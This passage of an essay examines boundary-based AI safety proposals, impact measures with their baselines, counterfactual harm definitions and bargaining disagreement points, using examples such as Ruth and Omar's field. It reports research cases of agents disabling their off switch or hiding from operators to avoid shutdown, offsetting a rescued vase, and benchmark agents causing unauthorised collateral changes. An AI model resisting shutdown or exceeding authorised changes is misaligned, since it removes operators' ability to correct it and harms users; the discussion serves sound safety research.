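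People sometimes want even the boundary of the skin to be crossed. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* observed that most people would approve of killing Hitler in 1940. Lakin wondered whether the theory needed a rule to minimise net boundary violations, but he disliked how close this came to utilitarianism. Such a rule would also allow the trade-offs between people that davidad's night watchman rules out.

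### One obvious place, or several

In a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Evan Miyazono, the founder of Atlas Computing, pointed out that the boundaries of property and communities vary with culture and law, so somebody has to choose among several possible locations. He contrasted these boundaries with ones that most people would intuitively put in the same place, such as the one around a human being. He guesses that for preserving life, a best boundary will emerge without anyone having to choose it.

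Miyazono's hard cases are all about bodies, which suggests that the body has no single obvious boundary and that we have to choose where to draw it, as we do with property.

He asks when a fetus or baby gets a boundary of its own. According to a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, the biologist Michael Levin seemed to define an organism's boundary by a shared electromagnetic field, and the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup by a shared metabolism. These criteria could easily give different results for a fetus, which has its own heartbeat but gets its oxygen from its mother's blood. Even if they agreed that there were two boundaries, one inside the other, an AI defending both couldn't act when a pregnancy threatened the mother's life unless someone had ranked the boundaries. After the birth, everyone can see the baby's skin, but other people will decide for years what may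 cross it.

Miyazono's next case is euthanasia. A doctor who gives a dying patient a lethal injection at her request destroys her bodily boundary if its purpose is to keep her body alive, but respects it if its purpose is to let her decide what happens to her. On the second view, an AI that stopped the doctor would violate her boundary. Her skin is in the same place on both views, so the boundary's physical location can't settle which is right. Davidad's prohibitions on doing harm and on disrespecting autonomy conflict here.

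People routinely expose each other to toxins. Everyone exhales carbon dioxide near other people, and hosts serve their guests alcohol. Miyazono asks what quantity of which substance violates a boundary, and finds it hard to think of a single compelling rule, though he acknowledges that this may be his own failing.

A threshold for each polluter would not fully solve the problem. If nobody may expose Ruth to more than a thousandth of a harmful dose, a thousand factories can still poison her while each one complies. Someone raised a similar worry about Lakin's proposal, that a little toxic gas from one AI might be harmless while the same amount from each of a billion AIs made the planet uninhabitable. A cap on the total would protect Ruth, but somebody would have to divide the permitted amount among the factories and so decide who is entitled to pollute, even though the boundary in question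 is only her skin.

### Who may open a boundary?

An AI that protected skin without exception would endanger hospital patients by preventing surgery. In his exchange with Lakin, davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to have a surgeon cut out a cancerous tumour. He says that without "boundary protocols", the people involved could do nothing to stop an overzealous protector from blocking the operation. A boundary protocol is, roughly, a procedure that makes cooperation safe for the agents who follow it. The idea comes from Critch. Davidad thought it would be strictly better than his own version of boundaries if it worked out, but he didn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

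Consent is simplest for Critch's two paramecia, because each opens its own membrane and neither needs anyone to consent on its behalf. Human consent is more complicated. A parent consents to a child's operation, a court may consent for an adult who can't understand the choice, and in an emergency the hospital usually goes ahead without asking anyone. In most countries a patient may give away a kidney but may not sell it. So a waiver settles whether a crossing is allowed only if we know who may waive what, and rules about that are a small theory of entitlement. Lakin accepts that consent removes the conflict in the surgeon's case, but he adds in his compilation that in many other cases consent doesn't cancel a violation. He doesn't name those cases, though anyone writing a protocol would have to specify them.

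The problem grows as the boundary includes more people. A comment on *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* lists three welcome crossings: persuading someone to accept a vaccine, eating at a friend's house by invitation, and visiting a country as a tourist. An adult can consent to her own vaccination. But the friend may share the house with three other tenants, one of whom bought the food, and a government that admits tourists acts on behalf of millions of residents, some of whom would prefer fewer visitors.

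Another comment there describes a membrane as a filter that an agent adjusts, and warns that a manipulated agent may adjust it to let in harmful things. A protocol therefore also has to specify which kinds of pressure invalidate consent. For example, when Omar demands that Ruth mend his wall in return for water, her agreement shouldn't count if she has a right to the water, and an AI can't tell from her signature on a contract whether she has that right.

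### Everyone's boundary at once

One critic in the discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* suspected that every definition of a membrane would fail in at least one of two ways. Either it would be easy to think of ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing the membrane, or people with similar membranes wouldn't be able to live together. To illustrate the second failure, the critic imagined someone saying "my membrane is my entire state", meaning a US state.

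Suppose a person claimed all of Ohio as their membrane. They would be very safe as long as nobody pierced it, but nearly twelve million other people live in Ohio, and each could make the same claim. They would pierce one another's membranes whenever they went to the shops, and would have to treat this as acceptable by implied consent. The critic objects that implied consent, rather than the membrane, would then determine which actions are acceptable.

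Even boundaries that aren't very large can conflict. Suppose each person's boundary covers everything they care about, and only one pair of people in a million cares about something in incompatible ways. A town of 5,000 people contains about 12.5 million pairs, so it would have about a dozen such conflicts, while a world of eight billion people would have about 32 trillion.

Another participant fairly objected that the critic hadn't shown that every possible definition must fail. Millions of people in Ohio live in homes that protect them from a lot without overlapping much. But surveyors and courts keep those homes from overlapping by assigning each piece of ground to someone. The residents couldn't get the same result by each declaring a boundary. Lakin is also wary of relying on such declarations, because people who rely on them "can get mugged too easily".

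Boundaries also conflict when one lies inside another. The participant who defended membranes argued that a friendship, a family, a company or a city acts as a loosely unified being with its own membrane. An AI might give weight to all of these, but most to individual human beings. The participant agreed that writing this priority in by hand, as had been suggested, might serve as a backstop, but asked about dogs and about people outside whichever group the AI protects.

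The weights would have to cover cases such as the end of a marriage. If Ruth leaves her husband, the couple ceases to exist, and an AI that protected couples the way it protects people would try to stop her. The participant anticipated this problem and said that a theory must allow for membranes that dissipate without the individuals involved regarding it as a failure. But Ruth's husband may well regard it as a failure. The AI would need to know that Ruth's decision is enough to end the marriage, and it can't learn this by finding the boundary around the couple.

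### Harm that never touches the boundary

Another critic of Lakin's proposal imagined that Bob wants to hurt Steve. Bob gets an AI to create minds that Steve would care about, and then to hurt them, without Steve ever finding out. Steve's perceptions, thoughts and actions don't change, so there is no leakage or prediction error at his membrane. The AI doesn't need any information from inside the membrane either, because Bob already knew Steve well when the AI was created.

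Giving the new minds membranes too could fix this case. Similarly, an AI that kills someone's family pierces the family's membranes even if it never touches the survivor's. Narrow boundaries therefore protect each person better when everybody has one. They do little against isolation, though. An AI could offer all of Ruth's friends excellent jobs in distant cities without crossing anyone's skin. One reply in the discussion was that such things would probably hurt most people emotionally, but that the harm ultimately depends on a person's beliefs and interpretations, which are flexible in principle. Changing them seems a lot to expect of a lonely person, and even more of a bereaved one.

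The critic's main worry was that people can't patch every gap against an AI much cleverer than they are. If the AI wants to hurt Steve, it will find a way that nobody thought of, just as it would find a way out of a box people had built for it. The critic therefore wanted to make sure the AI never comes to want to hurt Steve.

One proposal would extend membranes to the AI's adoption of preferences. A powerful AI would take its goals from billions of people, applying the same rules to each. Each person's membrane would include the decision about which preferences concerning that person the AI adopts. Steve, for example, would have meaningful influence over the AI's preferences about what happens to him.

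Extending a person's boundary to include the AI's attitude towards them is ingenious, because the extension covers the AI's goals and not the things people fight over. Two people can each influence the AI's attitude towards themselves without contradiction, whereas they can't both have the final say over the same field. But the extension is supposed to be necessary for safety, not sufficient. An AI with no wish to hurt Steve may still treat a historical monument he cares intensely about in a way he finds unbearable.

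Someone still has to decide whose views about whom should count. Suppose Gregg sincerely believes that a decent AI must punish heretics as severely as possible, and that most people are heretics. He will reject the extension on moral grounds. Designers should overrule him, but to do so they need to assume an entitlement, although a very attractive one, that gives Steve a stronger claim than Gregg over an AI's goals for Steve.

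It is also unclear which preferences are *about* a person. "That field should grow beans" mentions neither Ruth nor Omar, but an AI with this preference would drive Omar's sheep off the land. If the preference counts as about Omar, then he and Ruth both have a claim to influence it, and they are again disputing the field. If it doesn't, an AI could ruin him while having preferences only about fields, fences and the price of wool.

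### Stopping at the skin

The best reply to these difficulties is that the body, at least, has a natural boundary, and that designers should not extend the boundary beyond it. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* comes close to this view. Lakin says a person's boundary is the skin and, for information, the person's own perception and interpretation. He defines a violation as infiltration across that boundary. One commenter called the line between agent and environment subjective and proposed defining it to fit human values. Lakin replied that he didn't think it was straightforwardly subjective.

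For most purposes he is right about bodies. Skin heals and immune systems fight infection without anyone deciding where the boundary should go. Each adult has one body, which almost never overlaps with another adult's, so billions of these boundaries can remain intact at once. Ruth and Omar both claim the field, but neither claims the other's arm, and people who disagree about nearly everything else also agree on where the boundaries of bodies are.

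The reply does rely on an entitlement, that each person's body is theirs to open or close, which slave-owning societies denied. It also leaves Miyazono's hard cases unsettled. But nearly everyone now accepts the premise in ordinary cases, and designers can state it in a sentence. An AI that relied only on this premise would not need most of the theory of property that the non-aggression principle requires.

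It would also leave people exposed to a good deal of harm. Such an AI may not lead Ruth off the field by the arm, but it may lock the gate while she is home for lunch. It may also buy her house from the bank and leave her to sleep in the road, or buy every farm in the valley and let the crops rot.

The separate list of goods that Lakin and davidad propose would address part of this, but supplying those goods raises the question of entitlement again. Suppose a drought leaves only one working well in the valley, and its owner, Omar, won't sell. An AI instructed to keep Ruth supplied with water must either let her go thirsty or take some of Omar's. It could pump the water without touching anyone, so a boundary at the skin wouldn't settle whether it may do so. An AI that could bring in plenty of water from elsewhere would seldom face this choice, but its pipes would have to cross someone's land.

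## Do impact measures have the same baseline problem?

Before anyone proposed teaching an AI about boundaries, AI safety researchers had tried another way to keep a system safe without teaching it everything people value. They gave it a task and penalized it for whatever else it changed. This penalty is called an impact measure. Its formula doesn't refer to property, consent or skin, so it avoids most of the disputes between Ruth and Omar. But it still has the baseline problem, which researchers have studied in more detail for impact measures than for boundaries.

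### A task and a penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with two errands. A robot has to cross a room, and the shortest path runs through a vase. Another robot has to make an omelette. Both will break something, but only the robot crossing the room could do its job without breaking anything. A flat ban on irreversible changes would save the vase and rule out the omelette, so Krakovna and colleagues let the agent break things at a price. At each step it receives

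reward = *r*(sₜ, aₜ) − β · *d*(sₜ₊₁ ; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the actual state of the world, and *s′* is the baseline state with which the designers compare it. The deviation measure *d* measures the difference between the two states, and the weight β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase is greater than the reward for saving a few steps by walking through it, while the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

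The simplest deviation measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. After one irreversible act it can't, and the penalty is already at its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking ninety-nine more. Relative reachability instead counts everything the agent has lost the ability to bring about:

*d*(sₜ ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max( R(s′ₜ ; s) − R(sₜ ; s), 0 )

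|S| is the number of possible states, and R(x ; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. If it needs N steps, R is γᴺ, where γ is 1 or slightly less, and if it can never get there, R is 0. Suppose that there are a hundred states, that γ is 1, and that the agent could reach all of them from the baseline. Pushing a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, might put 60 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.60. Pushing it to one side might cost 5 states, for a penalty of 0.05.

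Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea. Their method, attainable utility preservation, asks how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is doing nothing. Scale(s), the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), keeps the units of reward from affecting the penalty, and λ is the penalty's weight. The penalty counts gains as well as losses. If it counted only losses, it wouldn't deter an agent that is about to be switched off from hiding from its operators, because hiding would let the agent pursue nearly any goal better.

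The other goals can be chosen at random. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, five random goals were enough to make the agent careful. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so the designers don't have to guess which of those goals people have.

Both formulas measure what *the agent* can still do. If an AI padlocks Omar's gate and keeps the key, it can still reach almost every state it could reach before, so relative reachability gives it only a small penalty, even though Ruth can no longer get to the well.

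### The sushi belt and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, simulated rooms a few squares across. The agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts, seeing only its reward and penalty. The researchers kept a separate score, with 1 for the behaviour a designer would want and 0 for the behaviour the test was meant to expose. For each penalty they used the weight, β, that scored best, so a badly chosen weight can't explain a bad result.

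The starting-state baseline is the world as the agent found it. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. The agent can reach the goal just as quickly without touching the sushi. But once the customer has eaten it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored 0, and an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. It was only by accident that the cruder measure didn't cause interference. Because the belt keeps moving, the agent can't get back to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't affect the agent's choices.

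Interference would be much worse outside a restaurant. If the belt carried a prisoner towards his release, this agent would have a reason to keep him imprisoned. Davidad's rule, by contrast, only fails to forbid an AI from pouring more concrete around someone already confined.

The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with what it would be like now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent can ignore it. But this baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. In another gridworld, a vase is travelling towards the end of the belt, where it will break, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized at every later step that the vase is whole. Suppose the penalty is 2 points a step and fifteen steps remain. The agent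 loses 30 points if it leaves the vase safe, but only about 6 if it puts the vase back and lets it break after three steps. It keeps its 50 points either way, so it puts the vase back.

Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. With the inaction baseline and γ below 1, an agent with a relative reachability penalty scored 0 on the vase task, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. After collecting its reward for curing a patient, a nursing robot with the same penalty could have a reason to bring the disease back.

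The measure of lost options penalises an unbroken vase when γ is below 1 because states with a broken vase take longer to reach from a world in which it is whole, and the formula counts that delay as a loss. Setting γ to 1 removes the penalty for delay and so prevents the offsetting. But the agent then incurs no penalty for any change it could reverse, including locking Ruth in a room if it could unlock the door again.

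Stepwise inaction, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, given everything that has already happened. The agent receives a single penalty for rescuing the vase, when it gets the reward. After that, the unbroken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The table shows how the agents with relative reachability and γ below 1 behave.

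| Baseline | Box in the way | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Pushes it aside | Takes it from the customer | Saves it |
| Inaction from the start | Pushes it aside | Leaves it alone | Saves it, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Pushes it aside | Leaves it alone | Saves it |

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with their measure in five gridworlds. With a starting-state baseline, the agent stopped a pallet that was on its way to someone. With an inaction baseline, it put the vase back, and with a stepwise baseline, it passed all five tests. When the measure penalised only losses, the agent disabled its off switch.

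Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase *on* the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes a broken vase. In Turner and colleagues' example, operators will switch the agent off in two steps unless it disables the switch. With γ at 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points towards the goal of staying on. But disabling the switch now incurs a penalty of only 1, because an agent that did nothing now could still disable it at the next step.

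The remedy is for the agent to simulate and compare two futures, one in which it acts now and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing throughout. This works in a gridworld, where the agent can have a perfect model of what happens next.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

The simulation still assumes that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving along a winding road. If it does nothing at any moment, the car crashes. Spilling coffee over the seats is no loss compared with a crash, so the AI isn't penalized for spilling any amount. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that simulating inaction from the start doesn't help if the AI took the wheel from a human driver, since the car was already moving. They regard choosing a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous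 control as an open problem.

A better comparison would be with a car that keeps to the road. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this, but say that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. This default would be a normality baseline, based on how a competent driver behaves, and designers would need separate ones for surgery and for running a power grid.

The AI that runs the whole economy and then stops is in the same position as the driver. Under stepwise inaction, doing nothing never incurs a penalty, which Turner and colleagues count as an advantage. By that standard, the AI may stop at any time. A comparison with a world in which nobody had ever switched the AI on would penalise stopping, but it would also penalise the AI for every disease it had cured.

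According to Turner and colleagues, each baseline contains an assumption about how the world came to suit people: that it was already well arranged when the agent arrived (starting state), that processes under way at the start would arrange it well (inaction), or that people and other processes keep rearranging it in response to the agent (stepwise inaction). These assumptions are reasonable for a factory floor but much less so for the household of Nozick's slave owner, which others arranged at the slave's expense. An agent that freed the slave would incur a penalty under all three baselines, and under the starting-state baseline it would also have a reason to stop him from escaping by himself.

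A similar assumption is explicit in recent work. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, want to separate catastrophes from broken vases. They use two reference points. The baseline value, V∅, is how well things go by the designer's preferences if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as before. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the value of a history unrelated to what the designer wants. In the building game Minecraft, for example, it might be a world of randomly placed blocks where a city would have stood. An agent's expected performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

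V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V∅

In their gridworld, V∅ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so an agent that lowers the value to 3.9 undoes half of what people had gained.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is meaningful only if V∅ is higher than V⊥. They expect this to hold in realistic cases, because people have spent a long time improving the world to suit themselves, and they call the exceptions contrived. I think they are right for a designer considering humanity as a whole. But a world of randomly placed blocks might be an improvement for the slave, and his preferences enter the formula only if the designer shares them.

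### Which side effects are bad?

Lindner and colleagues also show that offsetting is sometimes what people want. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will blow over a vase in the hall if the door stays open. Stepwise inaction with simulated futures penalizes the robot for the vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the robot then closes the door, so it gives the robot no reason to close it.

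Lindner and colleagues distinguish the means of a task from its consequences. Opening the door is a means, so the robot should close it afterward. Keeping the vase on the conveyor belt unbroken was the point of the task, so the robot should not undo that. They suggest that a causal graph could separate the two for tasks with a definite goal, since the consequences lie downstream of the goal, and they leave open how to handle other tasks. I doubt that the graph can do this alone. A cured patient and a hospital bill both lie downstream of an operation, so an agent that treated every downstream effect as the point of the task would preserve both.

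The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it matters. If an AI running a chemical plant is penalized for each kilogram of waste, it will prefer a reaction that releases a little poison to one that releases a lot of oxygen. A heavier penalty never reverses that preference, and a heavy enough one makes the AI shut the plant down. And if the AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage the AI from using it.

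Impact penalties also become harder to weight correctly as AI gets better at prediction. In a chaotic system such as the weather, walking across a room can change next month's storms, and an AI that predicts well enough will know this. If it is penalised for every such difference, it won't move. If the designers reduce the penalty's weight until it does move, the penalty may no longer stop it from causing a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights can be very small, so designers who lower the weight in steps may go straight from a paralysed agent to a dangerous one. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, it is easy to calculate the highest weight at which the agent will still finish its task. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any other goal. The penalty then equals Scale(s) and the total reward is 1 − λ, where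 λ is the weight, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes the task.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers still have to specify which effects are good and which are bad. Designers could do this by choosing the auxiliary goals carefully, but then they would have to write down what people value, which impact measures were supposed to spare them most of the work of doing. I think Lindner and colleagues are right about the poison but a little hard on Turner and colleagues. Random goals do protect a factory's vases and machinery, because nearly everyone is worse off when options disappear. They don't help when people want an option to disappear, such as a slave owner's option to keep slaves.

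### Harm compared with what?

One could penalise only changes that make a particular person worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a disease that kills half of those who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive, yet doctors prefer treatment 1, because treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it. A penalty based only on how many patients die can't reflect this preference. Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as

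harm = Σ P(y\* | a, y) · max{ 0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y) }

Here a is what the agent did and y is what happened to the patient. The default action ā is what the agent is assumed to have done instead, y\* ranges over the outcomes that might have followed ā, and U is how good each outcome is for the patient. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is the chance that a patient dies of the treatment but would have recovered without it.

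The result depends on ā, and Richens and colleagues say that they have no general method for choosing it. Their examples suggest why. A doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 gives the patient nothing. The natural default is treatment 1, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the chance that the patient dies and the treatment would have cured him. A passer-by also gives the patient nothing, but here the natural default is to do nothing, so the harm is zero. The doctor and the passer-by have done the same thing to the same patient. They differ in what they owed him, so a claim to treatment has entered the formula through the default. (Lakin thinks that membranes could supply the default instead.)

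Richens and colleagues consider it a strength that the user has to choose the comparison. Nobody can say whether a drug is effective without knowing whether it is being compared with a placebo or another drug, and they think "harmful" works the same way. This is a convincing account of how doctors talk, since context usually makes the comparison clear. But an AI that acts thousands of times a day without supervision needs the comparison specified in advance, including for cases its designers never considered.

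Even with an agreed default, it can be unclear whether someone was harmed. Alice robs Bob of one dollar, but if she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him of two. Bob is a dollar better off than if Alice had done nothing, yet it seems obvious that she harmed him. In a second case, Alice shoots Bob dead because Eve is about to torture him to death, and it seems that Alice did not harm him. Richens and colleagues point out that the two cases have the same causal structure. They get the expected answers by ignoring Alice's effect on Eve in the robbery and including it in the shooting. An AI that needs the formula to find those answers can't make this choice as easily as someone who already knows them.

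*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) includes a default level of wellbeing in its model instead of a default action, and an outcome can be harmful only if it falls below that level. This avoids having to say what the agent should have done, but someone must now decide how well off the patient was supposed to be.

Later definitions still contain a comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm against a baseline decision, and *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares pairs of actions. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show that pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. They imagine three ways of treating latent tuberculosis, an infection that is present but not yet active.

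| Treatment | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get a strain that resists strong drugs | 1/2 recover, with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get a strain that resists weak drugs | 1/6 recover, without side effects |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. Suppose a hospital uses its current practice as the baseline and adopts any treatment that helps at least as many patients as it harms. If it starts with no treatment, it will switch to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than when it began. This is a starker version of what happens when designers keep updating a model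 of typical shoppers.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to give each outcome a number and compare averages. If the six possible outcomes score from 1 for death to 6 for a full recovery without side effects, all three treatments average 3.5, and rankings by average can never form a cycle. The choice of baseline then doesn't affect which treatment ranks best. But Richens and colleagues' two treatments have the same average, since 80% of patients survive on both. Designers who use averages therefore avoid the baseline problem but can't distinguish killing a patient from failing to save one. Losing that distinction is a serious problem for davidad's night watchman, which must not make up for violating one person by helping others.

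### Permission instead of a comparison

Impact measures have mostly been limited to simple environments such as gridworlds because they need a full view of the state of the world, as *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out. Later work has kept more of their structure than of their original formulas. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction as its baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller AI models, and penalises an action by how far its scores differ from those of a designated cautious action, for example doing nothing.

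A side-effect penalty can also reduce the harm caused by language-model agents that work in teams. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents asked each other for favours, some of which could harm a team that wasn't present. With a penalty on such harm, it occurred in 24.1% of these risky favours, down from 43.9%. The agents also granted fewer requests (70.5%, down from 77.5%), so part of the improvement came from doing less.

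*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) drops the comparison. It tests AI agents on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the designers list the changes that the user has authorised. Any other change the agent makes, apart from a few bookkeeping changes, counts as collateral damage. For example, if a user asks an agent to answer a customer's email and it also comments on an internal ticket about the same problem, the comment is collateral damage even if it is useful.

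Eleven models caused collateral damage in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. When a user asked for "Alice's Q3 Plan email" and two emails matched, the safe response was to ask which one. On tasks like this, the models went ahead without asking 38.8% of the time.

An authorised message is fine however much it changes, and an unauthorised one is a violation even if it changes nothing important, so no one has to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This is the libertarian's answer about Omar's well, where knowing who has the right to the water also settles the comparison. It works in an office because no one disputes the user's authority over the calendar and somebody has written down what the user wants. *Task Success Is Not Enough* describes its list of permissions as a default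 that others can inspect, and doesn't treat it as correct for every purpose. If two users each claim the meeting room at noon, the designers have to decide whose permission counts, which is the same problem as in Ruth and Omar's case.

### From impact to boundaries

Critch hoped that boundaries would help with impact measures. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* includes impact regularisation, his term for this kind of penalty, in a list of eight problems that a better account of boundaries should make easier. He later suggested that an AI often does "too much" when it violates the boundary of a living or life-supporting system. One could turn the suggestion into a penalty:

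penalty = β · Σᵢ max( leakᵢ with the act − leakᵢ without it, 0 )

The sum covers living systems, and the leak could be Critch's infiltration or davidad's excess error.

This formula leaves out many irrelevant changes. The AI can move boxes, and it can cross a room even if that alters next month's weather, provided no resulting storm reaches anyone. It has no reason to put the vase back, because a vase isn't alive. The chemical plant may release oxygen but not poison, at least if the leak is davidad's excess error, because a model of healthy people doesn't predict that they fall ill. This answers part of Lindner and colleagues' complaint, because the penalty separates good waste from bad without a list of human values. The penalty also includes a term for Ruth, which relative reachability lacks.

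A penalty on crossing boundaries would include terms for animals too. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents will spend extra fuel to avoid killing animals that their instructions never mention. The penalty would give them a reason to, but someone would still have to decide how much extra fuel an agent should spend to avoid killing a mouse.

However, a boundary at the skin leaves out Ruth's vases and beans. An ordinary impact measure would discourage a robot from destroying them, without needing information about who owns them. Critch's phrase "life-supporting" may extend the protection to some of these things. *Part 3a* describes an organism's niche roughly as surroundings hospitable enough for its way of making decisions to keep working, and an AI that burned all the crops in the valley would spoil Ruth's niche. But "hospitable enough" needs a standard. After a bad summer,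 an AI that helps Ruth and takes a tenth of the harvest might leave her with less than she had last year but more than she would have had without its help.

The formula also keeps the words "without it". If designers deleted those words, an AI meant only to respect boundaries would start to defend them, much as the agent in the restaurant started to guard the sushi. To hold the AI responsible only for its own contribution, the designers have to specify what would have happened without it.

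Suppose an AI takes over from a surgeon halfway through an operation, with the patient's abdomen open. If the baseline is her condition when the AI arrived, leaving the wound open counts as no further breach of her boundary. If the baseline is what happens when the AI does nothing, she bleeds to death anyway, so a careless extra cut counts as no added harm. The sensible baseline is what a competent surgeon would do next, and to use it the AI has to know what the operation is for. It can't work that out from where her skin is and whose it is, even though everyone agrees on both.

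The three approaches compare as follows.

| | Non-aggression principle | Impact measures | Boundary proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitlement | Needed to tell the aggressor from the victim | Absent from the basic formulas | Little for bodies, a lot for homes and land |
| Baseline | People's rights, and a further standard for threats and offers | Starting state, inaction or stepwise inaction | What is typical, and what would have happened without the act |
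| Omissions | Allowed unless someone has a duty to act | Free under stepwise inaction | Mostly allowed, as with the withheld cure |
| Existing injustice | Wrong if the theory of rights condemns it | Part of the world to be left alone | Adding to a captive's confinement may not count |

An impact measure compares outcomes with a baseline without considering who owns what. If an AI ploughs the disputed field, relative reachability gives the same penalty whether the field is Ruth's or Omar's. A robot that Ruth sends to plough her own field therefore gets the same penalty as one she sends to plough her neighbour's. The non-aggression principle allows the first and forbids the second, so applying it requires knowing who owns each field as well as what counts as making the owner worse off.

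The sushi, vase and car examples all raise problems even though nobody in them disputes who owns anything. Even if Ruth and Omar agreed on a fence, an AI that respected it would still need to know whether to compare Ruth's harvest with last year's or with what she would have harvested if the AI had stayed switched off.

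## Can boundaries, agreement or law supply the missing baseline?

Perhaps boundaries give people their baselines, so nobody needs to choose a baseline before looking for boundaries. Critch (2022) defends this idea in *«Boundaries», Part 1* with bargaining theory, the part of game theory that deals with how people divide the gains from cooperating.

### A place to walk away to

Bargaining theories usually need a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. Negotiators call one party's side of it a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". In *BATNAs in negotiation*, Sebenius traces the idea to game theorists' "threat" or "disagreement" points.

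Ruth's preferences don't determine the outcome at which she has neither gained nor lost. In standard utility theory, a person's utilities show how much more she wants one outcome than another, but the scale has no natural zero. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise put zero in different places and describe the same weather.

Suppose that Ruth and Omar can grow 10 sacks of beans by working the field together, and that each of them values every sack equally. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that they should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If Ruth gets *x* sacks, and their fallbacks are *d*ᵣ and *d*ₒ, the product is

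(*x* − *d*ᵣ)(10 − *x* − *d*ₒ)

which is largest when *x* = (10 + *d*ᵣ − *d*ₒ)/2. In other words, each of them keeps the value of their fallback, and they split the rest equally.

| If there is no deal | Ruth's fallback | Omar's fallback | Ruth gets | Omar gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can use the field | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A fence gives Ruth a corner that yields 4 sacks | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| The fence gives Omar that corner instead | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
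| The corner is Ruth's, but Omar wrecks it, losing 1 sack's worth of effort | 0 | −1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Moving the fence changes the fair deal, even though the soil, the work and everybody's preferences stay the same. The bottom row shows why the fence also needs protection. Omar gets 4.5 sacks if he threatens to wreck Ruth's corner and 3 if he leaves it alone, and he never has to carry out the threat. By the same formula, any such threat benefits him as long as he would lose less than Ruth if he carried it out.

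Nash had recognised by 1953 that people can affect each other's fallbacks during a negotiation. Critch concludes that a disagreement point means little unless something keeps it safe. For many people, the home provides that safety. Norms such as minding one's own business and not threatening to attack people protect it, so everyone can go home and carry on if talks fail.

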